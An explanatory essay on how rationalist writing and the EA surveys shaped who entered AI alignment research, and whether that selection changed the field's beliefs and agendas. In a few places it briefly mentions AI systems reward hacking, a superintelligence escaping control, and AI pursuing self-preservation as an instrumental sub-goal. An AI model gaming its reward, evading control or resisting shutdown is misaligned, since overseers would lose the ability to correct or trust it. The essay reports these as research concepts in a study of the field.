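# How recruitment through rationalist writing shaped AI alignment research

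## The claim and the two routes into alignment research

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values, and above all to prevent a catastrophe once AI systems become more capable than people. The modern field grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, many of today's prominent researchers say his essays and his long Harry Potter fan fiction were formative in their decision to join the field. Other researchers started in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data, and turned to alignment later.

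A common claim about the field's history is that Yudkowsky's writing shaped who entered it. In its strongest form, the claim is that the first people to take the risk from AI seriously did so because certain essays persuaded them, so the early field filled up with people whom such essays persuade, while unconvinced readers did other work. If the readers who stayed also shared a temperament, such as a taste for abstract argument or a low opinion of established experts, then the field took on that temperament and may have chosen its research problems accordingly.

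Few other texts could have persuaded people. Ben Garfinkel argued in an interview, which the Future of Humanity Institute summarised in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that very little writing existed on how AI might cause an existential accident apart from Yudkowsky's essays and *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. None of this directly shows whether the essays were right. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) quotes a fellow forecaster who compares the advocates of AI risk with Christian apologists, but also with the people who compiled the case for evolution against creationism.

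### The rationalist route

The rationalist community formed around the forum LessWrong and related blogs. Its members care about reasoning well and have cared from the start about risk from advanced AI. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to the group blog Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts, known as the Sequences, became the seed material for LessWrong, and some of the first users came from his transhumanist mailing list, SL4, according to the site's own *History of Less Wrong*. In *A brief history of LessWrong*, Bloom (2019) credits the Sequences with attracting a large community interested in "the art of human rationality".

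Much of the Sequences concerns how to think. Yudkowsky had spent years trying to interest people in AI directly, with little success, so he decided to first explain the basics they needed to follow his more advanced arguments. A reader who came to worry about AI this way had therefore usually absorbed a style of reasoning first. The novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, teaches similar lessons through a Harry who studies magic by experiment.

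MIRI, originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), was the first organisation devoted to alignment, and it recruited from the same readership. In its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, posted on LessWrong, the institute sought anyone who could get things done, who "seriously aspires to rationality" and who had a passion for reducing existential risk. None of these three requirements was a degree or machine learning experience. The institute also treated the essays as part of its work. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked the institute's staff to list all its activities, they included Yudkowsky's work on turning the Sequences into marketable books.

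The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong for alignment research. To become members, researchers must win "significant trust" from existing members, which they can do by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. Transformer reports that a professional job in alignment is not enough to qualify.

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. It overlaps with the rationalist community and funds much of AI safety. One grant round of the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker, shows the overlap. The *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision* (2019) lists $50,000 for MIRI and $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran rationality workshops. It also lists $28,000 for giving copies of the Harry Potter novel to winners of two mathematics olympiads. A private donor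 eventually paid for the books, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, but the recommendation shows that the fund's managers thought the novel worth giving to talented young mathematicians.

### The machine-learning route

People on the machine-learning route already had training or a job in that field when they took up alignment. For years there were few of them. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the typical reaction to the suspicion people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

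The route became easier to take in 2016. Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. In the same year Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They named five problems that a machine-learning researcher could recognise as ordinary work:

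- negative side effects;
- reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the intended task;
- scalable oversight, which means supervising a system whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check;
- safe exploration;
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents this list as the technical form of concerns that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised as philosophy. If that is right, someone could enter alignment research through a machine-learning paper and still be working on a problem that came indirectly from rationalist writing.

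### Agent foundations and prosaic alignment

Researchers usually describe their work as an agenda made up of a problem, a method, and a theory of how the results would help. Two agendas are near opposite ends of the dispute.

Agent foundations, the agenda associated with MIRI, is mathematical work on goals, decisions and self-reference in intelligent agents. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out its problems. According to a later note to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the name dates from 2016, when MIRI wanted to distinguish this work from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel.

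One of its problems concerns induction, or learning to predict what comes next. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealised predictor. At each turn it receives one bit, a 0 or a 1, from its environment and predicts the bits that follow. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating the sequence. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. The predictor discards every program whose output contradicts the bits so far and uses the weights of the remaining programs to forecast the next bits.

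No physical computer could run Solomonoff's predictor in full, but it defines good prediction exactly. Soares and Fallenstein object that the predictor stands outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI is a physical process inside that world. The AI's hypotheses should then include only worlds that contain it. Nobody had a formal account of which worlds those are, what "simple" means among them, or how to score the AI's performance. This is the problem of naturalized induction. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later surveyed a range of difficulties with the same source, including that an agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world.

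Prosaic alignment starts from the opposite assumption about what researchers can usefully study now. It is the attempt to align a general AI that people might build with existing methods and without "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, popularised the word "prosaic" for such a system. *What just happened?*, a history by a researcher who worked first at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, quotes the phrase about new ideas.

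Scalable oversight is a good example of a prosaic problem. People can train a language model by rating its answers, but only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is hard when the answer is a computer program too long for anyone to read. Around 2018 researchers had several proposals. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. In Christiano's iterated amplification, many copies of a weaker system help to produce the training signal for a stronger one. Researchers can readily test these ideas on existing models, unlike naturalized induction. Christiano also cared more than MIRI did about aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*.

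### The four traits

People who make the selection claim have four traits in mind. The first is a theory-first method, meaning a preference for finding concepts or proofs about intelligent agents before experimenting on current systems. Suppose an AI's goal is to increase the amount of diamond in the world, and its designers define diamond by its atomic structure. Before anyone trains the system, a theory-first researcher wants to know how it would locate atoms in its own model of reality, particularly if that model turns out to describe quantum physics and has no atoms among its basic terms.

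Soares and Fallenstein use the example of chess to defend putting theory before application. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the full tree of possible moves. That search is far too large to carry out, but his description gave programmers the concepts they needed to judge practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many cases application has come before theory. But they argue that lives are at stake here, and that even extensive testing gives too little assurance about a machine that may devise plans its programmers never imagined.

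P(doom) is a belief, the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though definitions vary. Estimates differ widely even among people who take the risk seriously. Sempere put his own at around 10% and described meeting someone at an EA social event who gave 96% by 2070. In research, a person's estimate affects how much assurance they demand. Someone at 96% has little use for a technique that removes a tenth of the danger and will look for one that greatly reduces it, or for a way to stop AI development. Someone at 10% may consider a series of modest improvements a good plan.

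Distrust of academia means doubt that universities, peer review and credentials are good guides to who is right about AI risk. The usual sign is publishing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead of at a machine-learning conference, but this is weak evidence. In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer cites, Krueger listed the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave him for staying away from conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy. Only the first reason sounds like distrust, and it could just be convenience.

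The last trait is distrust of prosaic approaches, the belief that methods developed on today's systems will fail on much more capable ones. Yudkowsky holds an extreme version, that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and kill everyone. A researcher with this trait may believe that successfully training a chatbot to follow instructions is no progress on alignment.

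The four traits do not always occur together. The former OpenAI researcher who wrote *What just happened?* is enthusiastic about agent foundations as a way to align ordinary neural networks, which is theory-first work without the distrust of prosaic systems. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay about the field's shortage of entrepreneurs, comes close to treating the four as a single personality when it calls the cognitive style "most attuned to AI catastrophic risk" sceptical, risk-averse and theory-focused.

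Jacob Steinhardt, who entered machine learning in 2011, is another mixed case. In *More Is Different for AI*, he contrasts an "Engineering" approach, which reasons from existing systems, with a "Philosophy" approach, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced ones. He started out mostly on the engineering side. After years of thinking and discussion, he concluded that most machine-learning researchers significantly underrate the philosophical approach, though he still believed that its adherents underrate data. It would be hard to guess where he started from his later views alone.

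### Three links

The selection claim is really a chain of three statements:

1. Many early alignment researchers entered by the rationalist route.
2. Those who did differ from other alignment researchers in the four traits.
3. That difference changed which agendas the field pursued.

Each of these statements could be false even if the ones before it are true. The Sequences could have brought in half the field, yet those people might be no gloomier or more theoretical than their colleagues. Or the groups could differ sharply with little effect on the research, because funders or the success of large neural networks decided what people worked on. The statement about agendas is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing the actual field with a hypothetical one that different people had joined.

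General descriptions of the field as a close community do not settle any of the three. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), for instance, describes alignment as populated "to a large extent" by members of one epistemic community (a group with shared ways of producing and judging knowledge) whose motive is to reduce existential risk. But people can come to share a motive after they arrive. No known study records entry route, prior beliefs and later agenda for the same researchers, so assessing the whole chain requires combining evidence about different people, often from different years.

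### Why entry route is hard to code

Even the simplest of the three statements requires sorting researchers by route, and many had both kinds of background. Christiano was active on LessWrong from 2010 and, as Filan (2021) notes, finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 before he went to OpenAI. Shane Legg was an early LessWrong user who had given talks on the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. A researcher's employer doesn't reliably show their route either. According to *What just happened?*, DeepMind's technical safety team mainly hired people without traditional machine-learning backgrounds because it had trouble recruiting.

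Which route a researcher is counted under also depends on what they are asked. A student might hear of AI risk from a newspaper, take it seriously after reading the Sequences, and then complete a doctorate in machine learning. She would fit neither route if asked where she first heard of AI risk, the rationalist route if asked what persuaded her, and the machine-learning route if asked what she trained in. Interviewers have good reason to keep such questions separate. In the interviews with AI researchers behind *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, whether someone had heard of alignment and whether they would work on it were separate items.

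Here "entry route" means whatever first brought a person to work seriously on alignment, since that is closest to the question about persuasion. This definition relies on people's memories and does not separate out indirect influence. For example, an EA career adviser who has read the Sequences may persuade a student who never opens them. In a talk abstract from Princeton CITP, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the overlapping communities around effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the long-run future matters enormously) and existential risk have merged into one. Sempere faced a similar difficulty when he wanted to know what people in industry would think of AI risk from their work alone. He could not see how to isolate that impression, because the safety community might already have influenced them.

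Errors in coding which route people took can make the difference between groups look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose that two groups of equal size differ by D on some trait, and that a survey places a random fraction e of each group in the other. The survey will show a difference of (1 − 2e)D. With one person in five in the wrong group, 40% of the real gap disappears, so a small measured difference is weak evidence that the routes do not matter. Coding exaggerates the difference when the trait being measured helps determine who gets the label. If an analyst counts everyone who publishes on the Alignment Forum as a rationalist, "rationalists" will tend to avoid academic venues, whatever first brought them to the subject.

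## How recruitment can select for beliefs, and how to tell

Suppose we knew exactly how every researcher entered the field, and those who came through rationalist writing were much more worried about AI than their colleagues. This could be because worried people were more likely to join, or because people grew more worried after joining. Recruitment can create a wide gap in beliefs between a field and the public it draws on even if nobody changes their mind.

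### A numerical model of selection

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a thousand people read some essays on AI risk. Before reading, 600 of them put the probability of catastrophe at 2%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 50%, so their mean estimate is 9.2%. The essays don't change anyone's estimate. The readers learn only that the field exists, and some of them go to work in it. The table shows how many join from each group, with the entry rate in brackets.

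| Estimate of catastrophe | Readers | Entrants, strong selection | Entrants, weak selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 6 (1%) | 12 (2%) |
| 10% | 300 | 15 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| 50% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 8 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 51 | 32 |
| Mean estimate | 9.2% | about 33% | 17% |

Under strong selection, the field's mean estimate is about three and a half times that of the readers. Thirty of its 51 members put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, a view that only one reader in ten holds. Under weak selection, the most worried readers are four times as likely to join as the least worried, instead of thirty times, but the field's mean is still almost twice the readers'.

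If a group has n readers, an estimate p and an entry rate r, the field's mean estimate is the sum of n × r × p over all groups, divided by the sum of n × r. Only the ratios between the entry rates affect this mean. Doubling all three rates would double the size of the field and leave its mean at 33%, so we can't tell from a field's size how strongly belief affected entry.

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* explains that the effect can be stronger when people hear a case in several rounds. Each listener judges an argument's strength with some random error. Those who find the first round unconvincing leave, and the rest hear the next. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments believe the conclusion, because few others stayed to hear them.

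The same post describes another effect on believers' confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a case has five steps and each listener has an 80% chance of accepting any one of them. Only about a third of listeners would accept all five. But whichever step a sceptic rejects, four in five listeners find it convincing. Believers can therefore think that each objection is weak, even though most people would reject the case as a whole.

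### Four other explanations

Some evidence suggests that economics students are more self-interested and more conservative than their peers, and economists have studied whether socialisation, rather than selection, explains the difference. In *Economics indoctrination or selection*, Frey, Pommerehne and Gygi distinguish a selection hypothesis, that students form their attitudes before they study economics, from an indoctrination hypothesis, that they pick them up in class.

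Measuring people's beliefs before they start can help separate selection from influence. *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a study that did this with 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Some were taking intermediate microeconomics, and a control group was taking nutrition. All played games for real money and answered questions about policy at the start and end of the semester. At the start, the economics students already had a far more favourable opinion of markets than the nutrition students, and were slightly further to the right and slightly less generous. Over the semester, the two groups' views changed by about the same amount, except possibly on immigration, where the economics students became less opposed to a highly restrictive statement.

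One semester is short compared with a career, and other data show both processes at once. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) followed students through college and found that those who arrived as liberals took more courses from Democratic instructors. The liberal share also rose during college, from 61% to 69%, and every major shifted to the left. Someone who studied only one department might have credited it with a change that was happening everywhere. The same mistake is possible in alignment. If researchers' estimates rose after the release of ChatGPT, the rise would count as socialisation only if it was larger than the rise among comparable people outside the field.

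An easier design compares newcomers with veterans. *The differences in perception of radiological risks* does this for the nuclear sector, comparing groups that include the general public, new employees and workers already exposed to radiation. A difference between the public and new employees suggests selection, while a difference between new employees and veterans suggests socialisation. But comparing new employees with veterans can mislead in a young field. Alignment's veterans joined when the subject was more obscure, so they may have been unusual from the start. And if calmer members tend to quit, the average risk estimate will rise with years of service even if no individual's estimate changes.

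Members may defer to a few respected people, adopting their estimates without working through the reasons. The closest formal work is *Scientific Polarization* (2017), which models scientists who trust evidence less when it comes from people whose beliefs are further from their own. In the model, this mistrust is enough to split a community into camps without any selection. The model only partly fits because it does not include reputation.

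If deference explains the pattern, researchers' estimates should cluster around numbers that prominent people have stated. The estimates should also move when one of those people publicly changes their mind, even among followers who have seen no new argument. Selection predicts neither effect. A cleaner test would be to ask newcomers for their estimates before they know what anyone prominent thinks.

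A funder who expects catastrophe may prefer applicants who expect it too. This is also selection, but by grant-makers rather than readers. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) uses "schools of thought" for groups of researchers within a discipline who hold similar views on contested topics. It describes a reviewer bias that varies with how closely reviewers are connected to the authors they judge. Such a bias would matter in alignment, where funders and applicants often belong to the same community and early recruits can go on to judge later applications.

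The best evidence would be the applications that funders turned down. If the rejected applicants were just as worried as the successful ones, the funders' choices did not create the pattern. Researchers with university salaries or private means would be another useful comparison. An anonymous survey would also help, since some applicants may exaggerate their worry to please a funder.

**Learning from good arguments.** People in the field may be worried because they studied the arguments and the arguments are good. Readers of the essays who didn't join the field could help test this. In the strong-selection example, the mean estimate is 7.9% among the 949 readers who never joined and still 9.2% among all 1,000 readers. If the essays had taught people that the danger was greater than they thought, the mean for all 1,000 would have risen, and the estimates of those who never joined would very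 likely have risen too.

Surveys of people already working in AI cannot show whether recruitment selected for their beliefs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Even if the 21% turned out to be more worried than the rest, the idea might have persuaded them, or they might have read more about AI risk because they were already worried.

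An experiment that gave the essays to randomly chosen people would show whether reading them changes minds. A misleading essay can change minds too, so someone would still have to assess whether the arguments are good.

### Why selection does not refute a belief

People who see that an argument is sound are more likely to act on it. Suppose a thousand people read a difficult proof, and the fifty who follow it take up the subject. Everyone in the new field believes the theorem, and although their agreement is a result of selection, the theorem is still true.

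Philosophers discuss cases like this as irrelevant influences, which are causes of a belief that have no bearing on whether it is true. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) recalls the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, sentences true by their meaning and sentences true because of how the world is), while most Harvard students rejected it. Both groups presumably had reasons, but which reasons they found convincing seems to have depended on where they studied.

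De Cruz adopts fellow philosopher Katia Vavova's rule that people should lower their confidence when learning about such an influence gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. By this rule, an alignment researcher who learns that the field attracts people with her temperament should change her estimate of the risk only if there is separate evidence that such people misjudge risks, such as a record of bad forecasts.

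When recruitment selects for a belief, agreement within the field is weaker evidence that the belief is true. Suppose a sound argument would persuade 200 of every 1,000 readers and a poor one only 50, and that only the persuaded join. In both cases, nearly everyone in the field would hold the belief, so an outsider who sees only the field can't tell whether the argument was sound. Knowing the share of all readers who were persuaded would help. Members can also be misled. De Cruz warns that philosophers surrounded by like-minded people may come to believe that their positions are widely accepted elsewhere.

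### The comparison with philosophers of religion

Most academic philosophers are atheists, but most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers that De Cruz cites, 72.3% of the specialists were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* puts the specialists' figure at 69.5% and argues that they are the relevant experts because they have studied the arguments most deeply. The obvious reply is that believers are more likely to choose the subject.

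De Cruz's own survey supports the reply. She asked philosophers of religion how they came to specialise and whether their beliefs had changed, and analysed 139 responses, 85 of them from theists. About 44% of respondents gave a religious upbringing or identity as a reason for choosing the field. Only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, while 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers.

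If everyone who reported no conversion started with the view they hold now, 86 of these 118 philosophers began as theists and 85 are theists now. Conversions in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so the theist majority was there from the start. This is good evidence for selection. However, the survey relied on memory and on volunteers, and it would have missed anyone who lost both their faith and their interest in the subject.

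The comparison applies only partly to alignment. A religious upbringing usually comes years before a person meets philosophers' arguments, but hardly anyone grows up in a family that worries about superintelligence. On the rationalist route, the essays that made people worry were often the same ones that drew them into the field. This leaves more room for learning to explain their beliefs, but it also makes it harder to find out what they believed beforehand. Entry may also depend less on belief than in the example with strong selection, because someone who thinks catastrophe has only a 5% chance can reasonably spend a career trying to prevent it. And researchers can test some claims about AI by experiment, which could correct a mistaken belief that recruitment had brought in.

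De Cruz is less troubled by self-selection than by what she calls constraint. Because nearly all philosophers of religion have a Western Christian or post-Christian background, they treat Christian theism and scientific naturalism as the default options. Mormon and Jain ideas get little attention, though nobody has refuted them. The equivalent in alignment would be a research problem that nobody poses because everyone learned the subject from the same few texts. This part of the comparison applies well because it is about which work gets done, whether or not the shared belief is true.

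### Selection in the machine-learning route

Machine-learning researchers also chose their field, so they may not be a neutral group against which to measure the rationalists. Sjöberg, who studied how people perceive risk, pointed out that nuclear experts may have judged the risk to be low before they went into nuclear work, and gone into it partly for that reason. So they may be calmer than the public for reasons other than greater knowledge. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone may decline to help build it.

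The invented example can also include 10,000 people with the same mix of beliefs as the readers. If machine learning attracts 10% of those whose estimate is 2%, 8% of those whose estimate is 10%, and only 2% of those whose estimate is 50%, it gains 860 researchers with a mean estimate of about 5%. Recruitment on both sides could then produce a gap between 5% in machine learning and 33% in alignment.

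If those 860 people later move into alignment at the strong-selection rates of 1%, 5% and 30%, 24 of them do so, and their mean estimate is 18%. They are more worried than the colleagues who stay, but less worried than people who entered alignment directly, because most of the very worried had stayed away from machine learning. The two routes can therefore produce different beliefs even if alignment attracts people at the same rates on both.

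Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive may show a similar effect. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In predictions collected by MIRI, the median forecast from people working on AGI was about two decades earlier than that from other AI researchers. The collection has only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000, and AI Impacts concedes that greater expertise could explain the difference. Optimism about speed is also different from optimism about safety. Someone who expects human-level AI soon has, if anything, more reason to worry, yet the machine-learning route could select for both short timelines and low estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

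Better survey methods do not remove this problem. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others. Such checks help show whether the respondents represent the profession, but not how the profession's views differ from those of equally informed people who chose not to join it.

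Employment probably adds a further filter, since it favours tractable work. A doctoral student needs publishable results within a few years, and a safety team at an AI company has to show progress on the company's models. A researcher who thinks nobody can yet study the decisive problems by experiment will find it harder to get or keep such a job. She may leave, or she may take up a more tractable problem and gradually come to think it important. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a related complaint about the field as a whole. To find out whether researchers leave or change their minds, one would have to ask new employees what they think is most important, then ask them again a few years later, including those who have left.

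Machine-learning researchers may still be right. They work with AI systems every day and may have learned something about how easy those systems are to control, just as people who spend years on the arguments for catastrophe may have learned something about the danger.

### Selection on method

Recruitment can also select for how people like to work. The Sequences are a very long series of essays about reasoning, most of which give the reader no experiment to run or code to write. Readers who find that tedious give up early, so those who reach the field by this route have shown patience with abstract argument. A machine-learning degree or a job at a laboratory tests different abilities, such as getting an experiment to work and finding out why it failed. The two groups could therefore end up doing different research even if nobody prefers theory or experiment on principle.

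Economics again offers some evidence. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2017) trained a model to predict economists' politics from the phrases in their academic articles, using economists whose political behaviour was known. They found that economists with different politics sorted into different fields, departments and methodologies, and that predicted politics correlated with the size of the effects economists reported. According to Columbia Business School, moving from the most left-wing to the most right-wing researcher shifts results on taxation by as much as 17%. Because the predictions come from the articles, we can't tell from them whether an economist's politics or choice of method came first.

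Selection on method could make two unrelated traits look connected. Suppose a taste for abstract argument and a high p(doom) are independent among readers, but people rarely enter alignment through essays unless they have both, and most people who enter through machine learning have neither. Anyone who surveys the combined field will find that theorists are much more pessimistic than experimenters, and may conclude that theory makes people pessimistic or that pessimism leads people to theory. A survey of the original readers would show no connection.

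A doctorate teaches experimental skill as well as testing for it, which makes selection hard to distinguish from training. What people did before taking either route would help. If those who later chose agent foundations had already preferred pure mathematics or philosophy to laboratory work as students, that would suggest selection, whereas reading and colleagues would better explain their choice if they had started with the same interests as everyone else. It would also help to know how theorists responded when capable language models became cheap to experiment on. Those who had lacked only the means to run experiments could have switched, while those who preferred abstract work would have had little reason to.

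## Surveys of what brought researchers into the field

The most detailed evidence on how researchers entered alignment comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety, which asked people it considered promising how they had become involved. Their answers suggest that rationalist writing was among the larger influences on people who joined in the late 2010s, although most of them first came across the field's ideas in some other way. We know much less about people who joined earlier.

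### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who mostly worked on longtermist causes or were interested in doing so. It asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. It invited 242 people, and 217 replied. The questionnaire probably took about three hours, and each respondent could take $200 for completing it or have the money donated.

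Technical AI safety was only one of the fields in the sample. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose 2021) sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, with separate groups for AI policy, other AI work, community building and several kinds of research. A large group had not settled on anything. The published figures on influence combine all respondents, so we can't tell whether alignment researchers answered differently from biosecurity researchers.

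Open Philanthropy asked people for their "origin story" and how they first learned about EA or "EA-adjacent" ideas, which usually meant rationality or Bostrom's arguments about existential risk. Rose read the answers and gave each up to three tags, though most got one. That year's EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs for the whole EA movement, had a similar question, but respondents could choose only one answer.

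| Source of first contact, 2020 | Open Philanthropy | EA Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | about 26% | 16.3% |
| LessWrong, including the Harry Potter novel | somewhat above 8% | about 8% |
| School or university class | 4% | 2% |
| Slate Star Codex (a rationalist blog) | at most 4% | not compared |
| Bostrom's work | at most 4% | not compared |
| Podcast | about 2% | about 7% |

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* put LessWrong's share at 9.6%, and its *EA Survey 2020* reported a fall of 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, which implies about 8%. Open Philanthropy found a somewhat larger share for LessWrong and the novel among its own respondents. It also found that classes had introduced more people than either Slate Star Codex or Bostrom's work, which surprised Rose.

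The tagging rules favoured books over personal contact. If a friend mentioned the Harry Potter novel in passing, and the respondent loved it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. Counting every case in which another person played some part raises the share for personal contact from about 26% to 36%, or 79 of the 217 respondents. Many of these friends may have been rationalists, so the figure for personal contact probably includes some indirect influence from rationalist writing.

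### From first contact to later influence

Open Philanthropy asked separately what had helped people do good. Respondents first brainstormed about their lives since the age of 11 and chose the four factors that had mattered most. This produced 867 entries, including things like a supportive family. They then rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with EA, and picked the three that had helped them most.

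Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into points. An item got 1 point for each person it had slightly helped, 3 for each it had helped and 10 for each it had helped a lot, and it lost the same amounts for hindering people. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", the item got the average of −1 and 3, which is 1 point. An item's score was its share of all the points. Open Philanthropy also counted how often people named each item in the free-text answers, in their top four factors and in their top three from the list. It calculated every measure both with and without weights for how much good it expected each person's career to do.

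Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, puts Yudkowsky's works among the seven influences that did well on most of the measures. The others were:

- 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives careers advice;
- the Centre for Effective Altruism;
- local and university EA groups;
- the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford;
- the works of Bostrom;
- the works of the philosopher Peter Singer.

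LessWrong, CFAR and OpenAI formed a second tier, with high scores on some measures and lower ones on others.

These rankings probably understate the combined influence of rationalist sources. Open Philanthropy asked people to keep LessWrong separate from Yudkowsky's writing, and it classed 10 of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it. No single item received more than 10% of the points, so several rationalist items together could have outscored 80,000 Hours. We can't add up their scores because Open Philanthropy published only the top ten items on each measure.

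In Rose's (2021) *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, written works of all kinds received 20–30% of the credit on the 34-item list, compared with 60–70% for organisations and 10–20% for groups and discussion platforms. When Rose used only the top-four answers and included conversations with particular people, the share for written works fell to about 15%, and individual people received about 30%. When respondents named their top factors without prompting, they mentioned EA groups more often than anything else on the list. University groups received 64% of the points given to groups, or 76% with the career weights.

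How influential Bostrom's works appear depends heavily on the question asked. At most 4% of respondents first encountered the ideas through them, but they were among the most important later influences. People had often already heard of the ideas when they read the book that made a difference to them, so the answers about later influence are probably the better guide to how people entered the field. However, those answers could also include influences unrelated to entry, such as a workshop that made someone more productive years after they had decided to enter the field.

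Rationalist items also drew negative reactions more often than other items, even where their overall effect was strongly positive. If these reactions were typical, rationalist writing attracted some people and put others off, as strong selection requires. People it put off completely would not have been in the sample.

Prompting affected the rankings. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered freely. OpenAI scored much better when the career weights were applied, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Open Philanthropy recommends giving the four measures about equal weight and treating the results with some suspicion. I trust the broad finding that Yudkowsky's works were a major influence more than any exact ranking.

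### How LessWrong's share has changed

The EA Survey reaches far more people than Open Philanthropy's survey did. In 2020, 1,912 people answered its question about first contact with effective altruism. It is less useful for studying alignment researchers, since many respondents care most about global poverty or animal welfare. Its main advantage is that Rethink Priorities and its predecessors have asked the question since 2014.

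In 2014, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of EA through LessWrong, more than through any other source. The share fell to 9.6% in 2019, and *EA Survey 2022* lists LessWrong among the sources that had become less common. By 2024 it was still below 10%, while personal contacts accounted for 17.9% and 80,000 Hours for 15.8%. The share who called LessWrong important for getting involved declined less, from 44.1% in 2014 to around 20% in 2017, and has stayed near that level.

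This trend fits the claim that rationalist writing mattered most early on. If LessWrong was the largest source of recruits to EA in 2014, it was probably at least as important for alignment, which was much closer to the forum's interests. However, the 2014 figure may be too high if the survey circulated especially widely on LessWrong. Rethink Priorities found such an effect in 2020, when leaving out everyone who had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours cut that organisation's share of first contacts from 12.8% to around 8%.

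### The 2023 survey and funders' view of LessWrong

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, with about 350 respondents. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, reports some of the results. Respondents chose their top four influences from a long list. About 125 chose 80,000 Hours, 90 chose university groups, 45 chose Yudkowsky's writing and 40 chose the rest of LessWrong. Between 13% and 24% of respondents chose at least one of the last two, depending on how many chose both.

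Lightcone also reports Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates from the 2020 survey, which were about $46 per weighted point of influence for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Lightcone has an obvious interest in quoting these figures, and they are poor evidence of how many researchers came from LessWrong. Users write most of a forum's content for free, so its cost per point can be low even if it recruits fewer people than a careers service.

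The surveys help explain why a funder would pay for LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) lists $2.59 million over two years for the site and exploratory work on new projects, as part of a programme to expand the community working on global catastrophic risks. It also lists a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Good Ventures, the foundation behind these grants, later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Lightcone Infrastructure attributes this to concerns about reputation, and says most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding.

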